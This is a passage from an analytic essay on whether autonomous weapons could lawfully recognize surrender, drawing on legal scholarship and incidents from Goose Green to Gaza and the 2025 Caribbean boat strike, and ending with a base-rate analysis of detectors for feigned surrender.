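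The intention to signal is harder to set aside, because raised hands do not always mean surrender. A weapon could spare everyone whose hands are up without determining their intent, though it would also spare some people who were not surrendering. However, this approach works only for signs that somebody thought of in advance. A soldier with a broken arm might lift one hand. Another might push a rifle over the edge of a trench and kneel beside it with bowed head. A human observer could clearly recognize either act as surrender, though neither matches a standard gesture.

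Heller's further step therefore seems too quick. The ICRC commentary introduces laid-down weapons and raised hands with the words "in general" and calls the white flag "another way", which suggests that it is describing common practice rather than giving a closed list. Buchan found that even national manuals disagree about the signs. Even if the law concerns only acts, someone has to interpret them, and an observer who sees an unfamiliar act has to ask what the person is trying to convey.

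Recognizing surrender does not require access to a mind, which human soldiers also lack. They judge from posture, from what happened a moment earlier, and from what someone in that position would probably want. A machine that responded correctly to the same evidence, across enough unusual cases, would do everything Article 41 requires, whether or not its responses counted as understanding. Sparrow's argument then amounts to a requirement that the machine recognize signs nobody listed in advance, which is much harder than detecting raised arms. An argument from principle cannot show whether a particular system meets that requirement.

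Heller makes a concession that supports this reading. In the case of the mother and the toy guns, Heller first treats the problem as object recognition, which a machine might solve by identifying the guns as toys. If the guns look real but the mother shouts at the children to put their toys down, the problem becomes one of language, and a machine might recognize her words when the soldier does not. But if the guns look real and she shouts nothing so clear, Heller accepts that a human would be better at understanding her fear and at seeing the children's actions as play. The case concerns civilians who may be taking part in the fighting, and Heller does not extend the concession to surrender. It is hard to see why not, since a soldier stumbling out of a smoking bunker, shouting, with something in one hand, poses much the same problem.

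In a 2022 article quoted in Trabucco and Heller's *Beyond the Ban*, the legal scholar Elliot Winter says that a machine would need to observe, recognize and judge. Trabucco and Heller consider observation a clear strength of machines, which do not tire and can combine cameras with radar and laser ranging. They accept that recognition was still difficult in dense urban settings, though improving quickly. Machine judgement, in Winter's words, "still appears to be lagging behind that of humans". Heller treats surrender as a problem of recognition, whereas Sparrow's account makes it largely one of judgement. If the analysis above is right, standard gestures of surrender call for recognition and unfamiliar ones for judgement.

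The performance figures in these articles concern only object recognition. Heller cites Winter's 2020 article for a system that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothing, into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy, about the same as people. Both articles also mention a security scanner that identifies some types of weapon with nearly 95% accuracy. Those results help with Sparrow's easier problem, finding a uniform or a rifle, but neither system had to determine what anyone was doing.

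### What the law requires of the weapon

*Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013), another reply to Human Rights Watch, questions whether the law requires a weapon to read intentions at all. Schmitt and Thurnher, who then taught law at the US Naval War College, point out that the law bans a weapon outright as indiscriminate only if its users could never direct it at lawful targets. Otherwise, the issue is how people use it. In 1991, Iraq could lawfully fire its inaccurate Scud missiles at troops in open desert, but not at cities. By the same reasoning, they argue, an autonomous weapon that could not tell soldiers from civilians could lawfully attack a tank formation in remote desert with no civilians nearby.

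Schmitt and Thurnher also hold that the law may not set a stricter standard for autonomous weapons than for weapons that people operate. Pilots routinely fire missiles at targets beyond visual range, where they cannot read anyone's emotions, and Schmitt and Thurnher know of no serious claim that those missiles are unlawful in themselves. They acknowledge that software for recognizing gestures and intentions was at an early stage when they wrote, but do not think legality depends on it.

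This is a good answer to the claim that an inability to read intentions makes a weapon illegal everywhere, but it helps less with surrender. Tank crews in a desert without civilians can still surrender, and Daniele Amoroso and colleagues, whom Heller quotes, observe that the rule on surrender applies in every kind of warfare that involves people. The comparison with long-range missiles is also incomplete, because a loitering munition may come close enough for its camera to show raised hands. At that distance, an infantry soldier is a fairer comparison than a pilot a hundred miles away.

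Wood explains this difference with the Rendulic Rule, a principle from a war crimes trial after the Second World War. Under this rule, the law judges people on the information reasonably available to them when they acted. An infantry soldier clearing a trench can hear screams and look at an enemy before firing. The crew of a fast jet strafing the same trench has almost no way to tell who is wounded, and the law does not expect it to. For an autonomous weapon, the standard would vary with its sensors and its distance from the fighting. Wood treats poor sensors as a limit on where and when a commander may use the weapon, not as an excuse. This partly answers the worry that an army could weaken its duty by fitting a cheaper camera.

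Wood defends autonomous weapons but accepts that whoever or whatever carries out an attack, soldier or machine, must be able to notice a signalled surrender and act on it. A weapon that guaranteed the death of every enemy would also breach the ban on denying quarter. Wood therefore thinks all autonomous weapons arguably need at least minimal means of recognizing people hors de combat, unless commanders use them in ways that avoid the problem. Wood's example is a single strike that cannot kill anyone wounded by an earlier one. This would protect the wounded but not a soldier who raised both hands just before the strike.

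Wood has also moved away from the theory in the 2021 article with Umbrello that healthy, armed soldiers could be hors de combat because they were powerless against a column of tanks. Wood now calls it "arguably incorrect" to say that a defenceless enemy is always out of the fight, because someone who is neither detained nor incapacitated can still choose to keep fighting, even when that means certain death. If the later view is right, a recognizer would not have to calculate the relative power of the two sides, which was the most context-dependent task anyone had proposed for it.

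Trabucco and Heller had criticized Umbrello and Wood's 2021 article for a different reason. They took it to claim that autonomous weapons are unusable because the weapons cannot reliably tell who is hors de combat, and replied that recognizing surrender needs no sensitivity to context. This reply largely fails to address the article's argument, because Umbrello and Wood mainly discussed incapacity and being in the enemy's power, and expressly made no claim about what current or near-future weapons could do.

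### Comparing machines with tired and frightened soldiers

Heller argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps fear and anger in check. Heller returns to the example of the mother and her children, but makes the soldier a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, is terrified of dying and recently saw a close friend killed. The boys are fifteen, and there is fighting all around. Heller thinks this soldier is very likely to make a serious mistake, perhaps by taking the mother's fear for anger or by firing on reflex.

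The roboticist Ronald Arkin had made a similar case in 2013. Trabucco and Heller list Arkin's six reasons for thinking that machines could come to follow the law better than people do:

- A machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can wait and gather more information at the risk of its own destruction.
- Its sensors will eventually be far better than human eyes.
- It does not feel hate, fear, exhaustion or stress.
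- It is not prone to "scenario fulfillment", the habit of ignoring evidence that does not fit what one expected to see.
- It can combine information faster and from more sources.
- Working alongside soldiers, it could report their violations.

The argument that a machine can wait before firing applies most directly to surrender. If a soldier with raised hands moves suddenly, a human captor may shoot at once, while a machine could hold fire until it was clear whether the soldier was reaching for a weapon or stumbling. Expectations can also lead people to misread a situation. Schmitt and Thurnher cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the crew came to believe the airliner was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing.

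Trabucco and Heller add evidence from psychology. Noise, heat, lack of sleep and the threat of harm make people perform worse. In experiments Witt and Brockmole published in 2012, people holding a gun were more likely to classify objects in other people's hands as guns. If the effect carries over to combat, a rifleman may be more likely than an unarmed observer to mistake a surrendering soldier's bandage or phone for a weapon.

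These findings weaken the assumption that a human soldier is a safe standard, but they do not show that a machine can recognize surrender, because a soldier's mistakes are not evidence of how software would classify an unfamiliar gesture. Schmitt and Thurnher also note that emotions can restrain soldiers as well as drive them to atrocities, so removing emotion removes a restraint along with the danger.

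Some of the machine's advantages would depend on its owners' choices. It can wait only if the army is prepared to lose it, and waiting endangers any nearby troops it is protecting. Expectation can still bias the machine through its training data. If surrenders are rare in the examples, a classifier will tend to classify unclear cases as "still fighting", much as a nervous soldier would. Human labellers can also pass on their own biases, as the classroom exercise with military lawyers suggested.

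Whether it would be good enough for a machine to do as well as real soldiers is a separate moral question, and Sparrow sets out several possible standards for answering it. Trabucco and Heller treat the comparison between machines and soldiers as an empirical matter and say that no systematic comparison exists. They propose breaking each legal rule into the cognitive tasks it involves, measuring how well machines and soldiers perform them, estimating how far each could improve, and identifying the situations in which one does better. Their two worked examples involve a parked truck and a group of women cutting grass. For surrender, the tasks might include seeing both hands, noticing that a weapon is gone, and relating this to what the person did a few seconds earlier. The soldiers in the trial would have to be tired and under pressure.

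Writing alone, Heller is much more confident, and says it is only a matter of time before autonomous weapons comply with the law better than human soldiers ever have. But Heller acknowledges there is "no obvious way" to compare machines and soldiers on feigned surrender.

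## How soldiers have signalled surrender and how others have misread them

Comparing machines with soldiers requires some knowledge of how well soldiers recognize surrender. Sparrow writes that people often fail to recognize it in war, with tragic results, but offers no figures. Most of the evidence comes from single incidents. In some, the attacker could not see the sign. In others, the attacker saw it but mistook it for something else, or understood it but believed the law still allowed the attack.

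### Signs of surrender on land, at sea and in the air

Soldiers learn the signs of surrender from their own army's manuals, which differ between countries. Of the manuals Buchan collected, Cameroon's treats the white flag as the symbol of surrender and requires the other side to cease fire at once. Côte d'Ivoire's treats it as a request to negotiate and warns that people often mistake it for surrender. The Dominican Republic's accepts a white flag, coming out with arms raised, or yelling for a ceasefire. A 2005 American handbook, quoted by Channel 4 News, accepts "any means that communicates the intent to give up" and adds that there is no clear rule. Two soldiers could therefore follow their training and still disagree about whether someone waving a white flag has surrendered or wants to talk.

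Armies sometimes drop safe-conduct leaflets telling enemy soldiers how to signal surrender in a particular campaign. Coalition leaflets in 1991 told Iraqi soldiers to take the magazine out of the rifle, sling the rifle over the left shoulder with the muzzle down, and approach slowly with both arms raised. A soldier who followed these instructions would arrive carrying a rifle. In 2003, however, American leaflets told Iraqi units not to approach coalition troops, and instead to park their vehicles, put white flags on them and gather at least a kilometre away.

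Vehicle crews have to signal partly with the vehicle. A tank crew can turn the main gun to the rear, open the hatches and climb out. The first two signs are weak by themselves, because tanks often travel with the gun facing backward and commanders often ride with their heads out of the hatch. In its 1992 report on the Gulf War, the Pentagon said that a reversed turret is not in itself a recognized sign of surrender.

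A submarine crew surrenders by surfacing and coming out on deck, but it would do the same to use the deck guns. In August 1941, a British Hudson patrol aircraft damaged the German submarine U-570 south of Iceland. In the usual account, the airmen fired on the Germans who came out on deck and stopped when they saw something white. The airmen could not take prisoners, but they accepted the surrender and circled until other aircraft and ships could take over. In May 1945, the Allies ordered German submarines at sea to surface and fly a black or blue flag, which anyone looking only for white would have missed.

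Aircraft in combat have no agreed and reliable signal of surrender. The ICRC's commentary describes waggling the wings and opening the cockpit, but an opponent firing from beyond visual range would see neither, and few pilots could open the canopy of a fast jet in combat. Waggling the wings also has a different meaning under international civil aviation rules, where an intercepting aircraft does it to tell another to follow. The *HPCR Manual* (2009), a restatement of the law of air warfare by experts working with a Harvard programme, instead advises crews to announce a surrender on a common radio channel, such as a distress frequency. Leaving the aircraft is a clearer signal than any of these. According to Buchan, people who parachute from an aircraft in distress are protected because the jump itself signals that they no longer pose a threat.

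Some people cannot give the standard signs of surrender or follow a shouted order. Someone with a chest wound, an amputation or a paralysed arm may be able to raise only one hand or neither, and someone carrying a child or supporting a wounded friend would have to drop them to raise both. A person may not respond to "stand still" because they are deaf or do not know the language, and an explosion can deafen a soldier for hours. Many of these people are civilians, whom the law protects whether they signal or not, but an attacker who expects to see two empty hands may read the missing gesture as a refusal. Under Article 41, an obvious injury is one of the circumstances that bear on whether the attacker should have recognized the surrender.

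### Two white flags at Goose Green

British paratroopers met white flags twice on 28 May 1982, during the battle for Goose Green in the Falkland Islands. The commander of D Company described both occasions in an account that Arthur collected for *Above All Courage*. After missiles and machine guns had battered an Argentine position at Boca House, white flags began to appear all over it. Through field glasses, the commander concluded that the defenders were exhausted and wanted no more fighting. The company waited about twenty minutes for permission to advance. While machine guns and missiles covered the position, a corporal went ahead of the others to test the surrender, which was genuine.

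Later that day, Lieutenant Jim Barry, one of the company's platoon commanders, went forward to accept another surrender under a white flag. Gunfire killed Barry and two other soldiers and wounded several more. A US Army legal handbook quoted by Buchan calls the incident disputed and suggests that one group of Argentines was trying to surrender while another was not. On that account, the shooting was arguably treachery if those who raised the flag also fired, but not if other Argentines fired without knowing about the flag.

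ParaData, an online archive on British airborne forces, gives a different explanation. In this version, both sides could see the flag, but Barry and the Argentines each thought the other was surrendering, and fire from Barry's own side on Darwin Hill added to the confusion. None of the three accounts cites an official inquiry, so it remains unclear which is right. The handbook's practical lesson is that whoever raises a white flag has to come forward.

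The main surrender came the next day. More than 900 Argentines, still fully armed, came out to meet three small platoons, and nobody fired. Officers had arranged the surrender beforehand, so the British did not have to judge the Argentines' intent from their rifles. An observer who saw only hundreds of armed soldiers advancing on a much smaller force could easily have mistaken the surrender for an attack.

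### Surrenders to aircraft in 1991 and 2007

Near the end of the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, surrendered to a US Navy drone. The battleship USS *Wisconsin* was using the drone, a small propeller-driven Pioneer with a camera, to find targets and correct its gunfire, so the Iraqis had reason to connect the sound of its engine with shelling. When it flew low over them, they waved white cloth, and the sailors watching the video understood. People often describe this as the first surrender to an unmanned aircraft. It shows that soldiers can signal surrender clearly to someone watching through a camera, but not that a machine can recognize the signal, because people interpreted the video. The Pioneer was also unarmed, so the sailors could keep watching without having to decide within seconds whether to break off an attack by the drone itself. Not every case from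 that war was so clear. Buchan mentions a legal study of whether Iraqi soldiers on oil platforms had effectively expressed an intention to surrender before American helicopters attacked them.

In the 2007 Apache attack, a military lawyer advised that nobody could surrender to an aircraft, but the actions of the two men targeted also complicate the case. Huffington Post (2010) dates the log to 22 February 2007 and connects the men with a mortar attack on coalition forces near Baghdad. In the log as printed by Common Dreams (2010), the helicopter fired on their truck and they got out, wanting to surrender, but then got back in and headed north. The crew received the lawyer's advice and clearance to attack, and missed with a Hellfire missile. The men ran into a shack, and the helicopter destroyed it, killing both.

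The return to the truck matters because an attempt to escape ends the protection that surrender gives. The crew might have argued that the men had abandoned their surrender, but the men might equally have driven off because nobody had acknowledged them and the helicopter that had just shot at them was still overhead. The log does not show why they left, and the lawyer's stated reason for the advice would have applied just as well if they had stood still with their hands up.

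Channel 4 News, which could not verify that the logs were authentic, asked Mark Ellis, executive director of the International Bar Association, about the case. Ellis thought the law protected the men if the pilot thought they were surrendering, whether they surrendered to a soldier, a tank or an aircraft. He also thought the records, if accurate, justified an investigation into a possible war crime. None of these news reports describes an official finding.

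Other crews in Iraq did accept surrenders from the air, so surrendering to a helicopter was evidently possible in practice, whatever the lawyer believed. In one log, two men got out of a truck and surrendered after an attack with eight rockets, and ground troops came to detain them. In another, a helicopter team killed two of three men who had fled on a motorcycle. The third surrendered, and the team kept him in sight until troops arrived.

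Channel 4 News also describes a video in which a man leaves a vehicle, walks onto open ground and holds both hands in the air before an Apache fires on him. The military's log of the incident records an attack on a vehicle and one man killed at the side of the road. It doesn't mention that the man got out or raised his hands, so a count of missed surrenders based on the logs would omit this one.

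### Three hostages in Gaza

On 15 December 2023, Israeli soldiers killed three Israeli hostages, Yotam Haim, Samar Talalka and Alon Shamriz, in the Shejaiya district of Gaza City. As civilians, they did not need to surrender, but they had done much of what a surrendering soldier would do. According to *The Findings of the Investigation into the Circumstances of the Deaths* (2023), the Israel Defense Forces' account of its own inquiry, aerial footage showed them walking shirtless, with one waving a white flag. A soldier with a limited view of where they stood identified them as threats and fired, killing two.

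Haim, the third figure, fled into a building, and commanders ordered the troops to hold fire so that they could identify him. About fifteen minutes later, the battalion commander heard shouts for help in Hebrew, repeated the order and called out to the person to come toward the troops. Haim came out, and two soldiers who had not heard the order because of noise from a nearby tank shot him dead.

Accounts conflict on whether the first soldier saw the flag. Israel National News reported that soldiers from the unit said the shooter had not. But Fabian (2023), in *Battalion chief told hostage to approach*, quotes the army's spokesman as saying that the soldier saw a white flag and truthfully reported it after the shooting. The spokesman did not make clear whether the soldier noticed the flag before firing, so the soldier may have misinterpreted it or may not have seen it in time.

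Troops had already dismissed several calls for help because they expected a trap. On 10 December they found a note reading "Help" in Hebrew at a tunnel exit, next to a Hamas operative's identity card, and took it for bait. During a gun battle the same day, other soldiers heard shouts of "help" and "hostages" from inside a building. They suspected another lure, withdrew and directed helicopter and tank fire at the building. On 14 December, drone footage showed signs reading "SOS" and "Help, 3 hostages" on a building 200 metres from where the three later died. Blue barrels of a kind that troops had often found in booby-trapped areas stood nearby. According to Israel National News, which cites the broadcaster Kan, nobody told the battalion that took over the next morning about a sign, and the shooter had been briefed that everything north of the hostages' building was a combat zone.

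The chief of staff concluded that the army could have prevented the deaths and that the soldiers had acted without malice. Since the three held a white flag and were not moving threateningly, the soldiers should have confirmed who they were before firing. Fabian reported that the army did not expect to dismiss or prosecute the soldiers. The army was investigating itself during the fighting, which is a reason for caution, but its findings are critical enough of its own conduct that its basic account of events is probably reliable.

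### The boat strike of 2 September 2025

American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that they accused of smuggling drugs, killing nine people and leaving two survivors on the capsized hull. About 45 minutes later, Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of the military's Joint Special Operations Command, ordered a second strike that killed both. Turse (2025), in *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly*, reported that the survivors had waved their arms and that Bradley consulted the command's senior lawyer before attacking again. According to a lawmaker who described a classified briefing, Bradley said the lawyer had considered a further strike lawful. An official familiar with Bradley's thinking said the admiral had not perceived the waving as a "two-arm surrender".

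Five people familiar with Bradley's briefings told Turse that the survivors were waving for help or rescue, or to surrender. A source in CBS News' *Survivors of Sept. 2 boat strike were waving before second attack* suggested that they might have been trying to wave off another strike. The New York Times (2025) reported that people who had watched the video disagreed about what the waving meant, and that it was unclear whether the survivors had seen the aircraft.

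Accounts of what else they were doing also conflict:

- **Righting the boat.** Several lawmakers who spoke to Vazquez and Robertson, in *Video shows second strike hit before survivors could flip naro-boat, lawmakers say*, said the video showed the two trying to turn the capsized boat over.
- **Saving the cargo.** A source in WDEF's *Survivors in boat strike were trying to climb back onto vessel* said that they had tried to salvage drugs and appeared to be in communication with others, with boats nearby that could have picked them up.
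- **Drifting.** One of the sources for The Intercept (2025) said that there were no other vessels in the area and no time pressure, and that the military had a clear view of the survivors for at least 35 minutes. ABC 17 News reported that Bradley acknowledged to lawmakers that the two had been in no position to make a distress call.

If the law of armed conflict applied, the survivors' protection probably didn't depend on how many arms they raised. The American manual, which Turse quotes, protects people incapacitated by shipwreck as well as those who surrender, and a shipwrecked person does not have to signal anything. A hostile act would end the protection, so it matters whether the survivors were calling associates or saving the cargo. Trying to right a boat in open sea is poor evidence of hostility, since people would do it to stay alive. Turse reports that four former military lawyers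 strongly criticized the official defence.

It is also disputed whether the law of armed conflict applied at all. President Trump has claimed that the United States is in an "armed conflict" with drug cartels, while critics question the strikes' legality, according to the Associated Press's *US strike on an alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors* (2026). If there was no armed conflict, human rights law would govern the killings, and as Buchan explains, it permits a state to use force only where necessary and proportionate. The survivors would then have been protected even if they had not signalled surrender or been shipwrecked, and the first strike would be as open to challenge as the second.

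Outsiders cannot check most of this. Democracy Now!'s *Went to Sea and Never Came Back* (2026) reported on the first anniversary that the government had still not released the video of the second strike. Public accounts of the survivors' movements come largely from people who described that video or briefings about it.

### Which of these errors a machine would share

A machine would miss surrenders for many of the same reasons soldiers do. The soldier in Shejaiya had a limited view of the hostages, and in 1991, by the Pentagon's account, troops in an onrushing assault might not have seen a last-minute surrender. A camera behind the same wall or in the same smoke would do no better. But tank noise would not drown out an order sent to a machine over a data link, although jamming could block it. A weapon that received the aerial footage might also have detected the white flag that the soldier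 on the ground could not see well. A better view would not have corrected the response to the "Help, 3 hostages" sign, because people saw it in drone footage a day earlier and suspected a trap.

Machines could also make errors of interpretation like those at Goose Green and in Shejaiya. A soldier briefed that an area is a combat zone is more likely to treat an ambiguous figure as an enemy, and a preset assumption in software has much the same effect. Training examples from a district where apparent pleas for help had often been traps could also have this effect. A detector that requires two raised arms would make a different error, because it would always miss people who need one hand to cling to an overturned hull.

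Soldiers have also changed their judgments on new evidence. In Shejaiya, the battalion commander changed course on hearing Hebrew, fifteen minutes after soldiers had shot two people they took for threats. At Boca House, the company commander's machine guns had been firing on the defenders, but when white flags appeared, the commander looked through field glasses and concluded that the defenders had given up. To do as well, a machine would have to revise its first classification when new evidence contradicts it, including evidence, such as speech, that its target profile may not cover. However, the corporal at Boca House and Barry both approached to check a surrender, and a machine could do this without risking a soldier's life.

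The designers of an autonomous weapon and their legal advisers could build a mistaken view of the law into it. If they had built in the 2007 lawyer's view, every copy would have ignored every surrender, including the kinds that other helicopter crews in Iraq accepted. The error would have extended far beyond the one truck that the lawyer advised on. It would also have been easier to find, because reviewers could have examined the written rule before anyone used the weapon, whereas the Apache crew got its advice during an attack.

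Failures of will, in which a soldier recognizes a surrender and shoots anyway, are the strongest argument for autonomous weapons, but none of these incidents has been shown to be such a failure. The Israeli inquiry found no malice, and the admiral in the boat case had apparently received advice that the strike was lawful. The boat strike also shows that a machine's lack of anger might matter little, because a senior commander with time to consult a lawyer made the decision and could have made the same choice with an autonomous weapon instead of a missile.

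### Why the incidents give no error rate

These incidents do not show how often soldiers fail to recognize surrender, because nobody knows how many people tried to surrender in these wars or how many of those attempts the other side missed. The leaked Iraq archive contained nearly 400,000 files, but they recorded military events of all kinds, and at least one omitted a man's raised hands.

These incidents also became known for unusual reasons. Someone leaked the Apache logs. The hostages were the soldiers' own compatriots, and their deaths led to a prompt inquiry. Lawmakers saw the boat video during a political dispute. Accepted surrenders seldom make news, and missed ones may leave no witness willing to report them. The true rate of missed surrenders could therefore be much higher or much lower than these cases suggest.

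Experiments can measure both kinds of error, because the researcher knows who is a threat. In *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* (2012), Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans gave 36 police officers a video test in which suspects appeared suddenly and either fired a gun or surrendered unarmed. In the high-anxiety condition, a device could fire small plastic bullets back at the officers. Under that threat, the officers were more inclined to shoot in general and mistakenly shot more of the surrendering suspects. Their gaze did not seem to change. The researchers concluded that anxious officers relied more on what they expected to see than on what was in front of them. This resembles the Israeli army's account of its troops in Shejaiya.

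A person's apparent identity can also affect the decision to shoot. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Correll and colleagues used a video game in which players had to shoot men holding guns and spare men holding other objects. White players were faster to shoot armed Black men than armed white men, and faster to spare unarmed white men than unarmed Black men. When the researchers shortened the time allowed, the bias also appeared in the players' errors. The game tested recognition of objects, not surrender, but soldiers also have to judge people whose uniform or ethnicity already suggests an enemy.

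Neither experiment gives an error rate for soldiers in battle. The suspects appeared at close range on a screen, without the smoke, distance or fatigue of combat, and the surrenders were acted. The police study shows that the rate would depend on the conditions, since the same officers made more mistakes when something could shoot back. The least demanding standard Sparrow considers for a machine is to match the actual performance of soldiers in the field. Applying it would therefore require deciding which soldiers to measure and at what level of fear. Sparrow also points out that performance in the field includes that of soldiers who were negligent or did not bother to check, so a machine could match it and still do worse than a careful soldier.

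## Feigned surrender and what it does to recognition

Israeli troops in Gaza ignored hostages' calls for help because they expected a trap. Soldiers have reason to expect traps, since enemies have sometimes pretended to surrender to kill whoever came to accept. Each feigned surrender makes later, honest ones harder to believe. It also complicates the design of an autonomous weapon, because someone must decide in advance how much weight the weapon should give raised hands as evidence of surrender.

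### What makes a false surrender perfidy

*Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict* (Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis, 2015) divides the definition of perfidy into three elements. A person must perform an identifiable act, the act must invite an enemy to believe that he is legally entitled to protection or legally obliged to give it, and the person must intend to betray that belief. In a false surrender, the enemy is invited to believe that he is not allowed to shoot the person who appears to be surrendering.

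A deception with all three elements breaches Article 37 only if it leads to an enemy's death, injury or capture. The scope of this requirement is disputed. The ICRC holds that the customary ban on perfidy covers capture, but the United States does not accept this, according to *Perfidy and ruses of war*, a guide from the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. Price (2020), a US Marine Corps lawyer, notes in *Perfidy in Cyberspace* that the article's text does not mention failed attempts, although the ban includes them according to the ICRC's commentary.

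Article 37 does not cover some tricks that most people would call treacherous. Soldiers who send a few men forward under a flag of truce merely to delay the enemy do not breach it, though they do breach a separate and absolute ban on misusing that flag. Henderson and colleagues point out that destroying property by a trick does not breach Article 37 either. It seems to follow that a soldier who feigns surrender to get close to an unmanned robot and then wrecks it has not committed prohibited perfidy, because the robot is equipment.

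A lawful ruse, such as camouflage, also deceives the enemy, but not about legal protection. Under naval custom, a warship may approach under a false flag if it raises its own before opening fire, but it may not attack while feigning surrender or while its crew pretends to abandon ship.

Playing dead is perfidy if a soldier uses it to kill, injure or capture an enemy, for example by shooting a medic who comes to help. It is not perfidy if the soldier only lies among the bodies until the enemy has passed and then slips away.

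A sincere surrender followed by a change of mind differs from a feigned surrender. Suppose a soldier sincerely surrenders, sees that there are few guards, and grabs a rifle. The soldier loses protection at that moment and the guards may shoot, but the soldier had no plan to betray anyone when surrendering. A camera would record the same sequence if the surrender had been false from the start. A court can later look for evidence of a plan in orders or other soldiers' statements, but a weapon would have to respond before any of that was available.

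### Guadalcanal, Khafji and Makiivka

In August 1942, Lieutenant Colonel Frank Goettge, the intelligence officer of the US 1st Marine Division, took a patrol of about 25 men by boat along the coast of Guadalcanal. A Japanese prisoner had indicated that hungry men near the Matanikau River might be willing to surrender, and Marines had reported a white flag in the area. Japanese troops attacked the patrol after it landed, and only three men survived. Many Marines believed that the enemy had lured the patrol with a false surrender. The flag may have been an ordinary Japanese one, hanging limp so that its red disc was hidden, in which case nobody had feigned surrender. The belief in treachery nevertheless spread through the division and made Marines less willing to take prisoners.

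The Iraqi tanks at Khafji, a Saudi border town, are a better-documented case, though their supposed surrender signal may not have been one. In January 1991 they approached with their guns pointing backward, then swung them forward when the fighting began. Press reports suggested perfidy, but the Pentagon rejected this in its 1992 report because it did not accept a reversed turret as a surrender signal. It acknowledged that there may have been confusion, because coalition troops were then under orders to fire only in response to a clear sign of hostile intent or a hostile act.

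The same report describes two incidents that the Pentagon did consider perfidious. In one, Iraqi soldiers waved a white flag and laid down their weapons. When a Saudi patrol advanced to accept the surrender, other Iraqis fired on it from buildings on both sides of the street. In the other, an Iraqi officer walked toward coalition troops with his hands up, then drew a hidden pistol and fired before they killed him. The officer almost certainly feigned surrender. It is less clear that the soldiers with the flag did, because they may not have known what the men in the buildings intended. Some of the same doubt surrounds Lieutenant Barry's death at Goose Green.

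Videos from Makiivka, a village in eastern Ukraine, show how one person's act can put a whole group's protection in dispute. In November 2022, Russian soldiers came out of an outbuilding one at a time with their hands up and lay face down in a yard in front of Ukrainian troops. Another man then emerged and opened fire, and the recording ended. Later drone footage showed the Russians dead, most of them roughly where they had been lying. The New York Times analysed the videos, counted at least 11 bodies and reported that the men appeared to have been shot at close range.

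Russia called the deaths an execution of prisoners. Ukraine's human rights commissioner, Dmytro Lubinets, said that the Russians had staged the surrender and that returning fire was not a crime. The UN human rights office thought the videos were probably authentic and called for an investigation. The legal answer depends largely on the seconds missing from the recording. Ukrainian soldiers could certainly shoot the gunman. Hitting men on the ground while firing at him would be very different from shooting those men once he was dead. The gunman's act does not show that the others had agreed to it, and a man lying face down who knew nothing of the plan was still out of the fight.

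Suspicions of perfidy can also persist without evidence. The Australian cruiser HMAS *Sydney* sank in 1941 after coming unusually close to a disguised German raider, the *Kormoran*. For decades, some people argued that only a trick such as a pretended surrender could explain why the *Sydney*'s captain went so close. Henderson and colleagues report that an official inquiry in 2009 spent about 34 pages on these theories and found no evidence for any of them.

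### When a soldier may fire on an apparent surrender

A person with raised hands loses protection by committing a hostile act or trying to escape, and soldiers don't have to wait until they are fired on. A soldier who reasonably believes a prisoner is grabbing a grenade may shoot, even if the object turns out to be a water bottle.

General distrust is a much weaker reason. A rumour that the enemy fakes surrenders may justify staying in cover or ordering people to come forward with their hands visible, but it is very weak evidence about the particular person giving up. One side's treachery also does not release the other side from its duties. Commanders who responded to a false surrender by ordering their troops to take no more prisoners would be denying quarter.

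The hardest case may be a unit that has already tricked the attacker once. Sparrow imagines troops who signal surrender to an autonomous weapon and start firing as soon as it breaks off its attack. The weapon could plausibly classify that as perfidy. But if the unit signals surrender again, attacking it would require great confidence that the first surrender was a deliberate trick and that the second is too. Soldiers who faked one surrender may later run out of ammunition and sincerely want to give up.

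### Exploitable or suspicious

Sparrow sees a dilemma for the designer. If a weapon holds fire whenever anyone appears to surrender, soldiers will signal surrender as soon as it threatens them and resume fighting when it leaves. If it attacks those who feign surrender, it has to judge whether each person really intends to surrender.

The first option has a further drawback, because the trick might go unpunished. Sparrow points out that other people would learn of it only if the weapon recorded or transmitted what happened, and that the enemy might destroy the weapon along with its recordings. If a weapon attacked only people who were firing, enemy troops could also stop firing until it had gone, which Sparrow accepts would not be perfidy.

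A weapon that cannot take prisoners makes the problem worse. Soldiers who sincerely surrender to it may eventually rejoin the fight if no captor arrives. Their enemies might then come to treat every surrender to a machine as a fraud, a prospect Sparrow calls disastrous.

Holding fire on everyone who shows signs of surrender is less legally burdensome than trying to detect who is faking. If Heller is right that protection depends on outward acts, an autonomous weapon could hold fire, keep watching, and attack again only if someone picks up a weapon. An army would lose military advantage this way, and the pressure to build a detector of false surrender would come mostly from commanders unwilling to accept that loss.

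Such a detector would face a statistical problem even if it were fairly accurate. Suppose that 1,000 people appear to surrender and 20 of them are pretending. If the detector catches 90% of the pretenders and wrongly flags 5% of the sincere, it will flag 18 pretenders and 49 sincere people. These figures are invented, since nobody knows how often surrenders are feigned.

| | Flagged as false | Accepted as sincere | Total |
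|---|---|---|---|
| Feigned surrenders | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Sincere surrenders | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Of the 67 people flagged, 49 (73%) are sincere. If the weapon fired on everyone flagged, it would kill nearly three people who had really surrendered for each pretender it stopped. In recognition terms, each of those 49 would be a miss, and each of the two undetected pretenders would be a false alarm. It would be unreasonable to conclude that a particular surrender was false from a flag that is wrong about three times in four.

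This result occurs because pretence is rare. If 200 of the 1,000 were pretending, the same detector would flag 180 of them and 40 sincere people, so only 18% of those flagged would be sincere. With 20 pretenders, getting the sincere share of those flagged below 10% would mean wrongly flagging fewer than two of the 980 sincere people, an error rate of about 0.2%.

It is hard to see how anyone would train a detector to that standard. Its developers would need many examples of surrenders known to be false, and historians still disagree about the flag on Guadalcanal. People feigning surrender also try to look sincere, so they would have reason to avoid whatever distinguished false surrenders in the training data, such as a certain way of walking or a delay in dropping the rifle. The detector might also learn to flag people who move oddly for other reasons, including the wounded and the terrified.

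### Machines that can afford to wait

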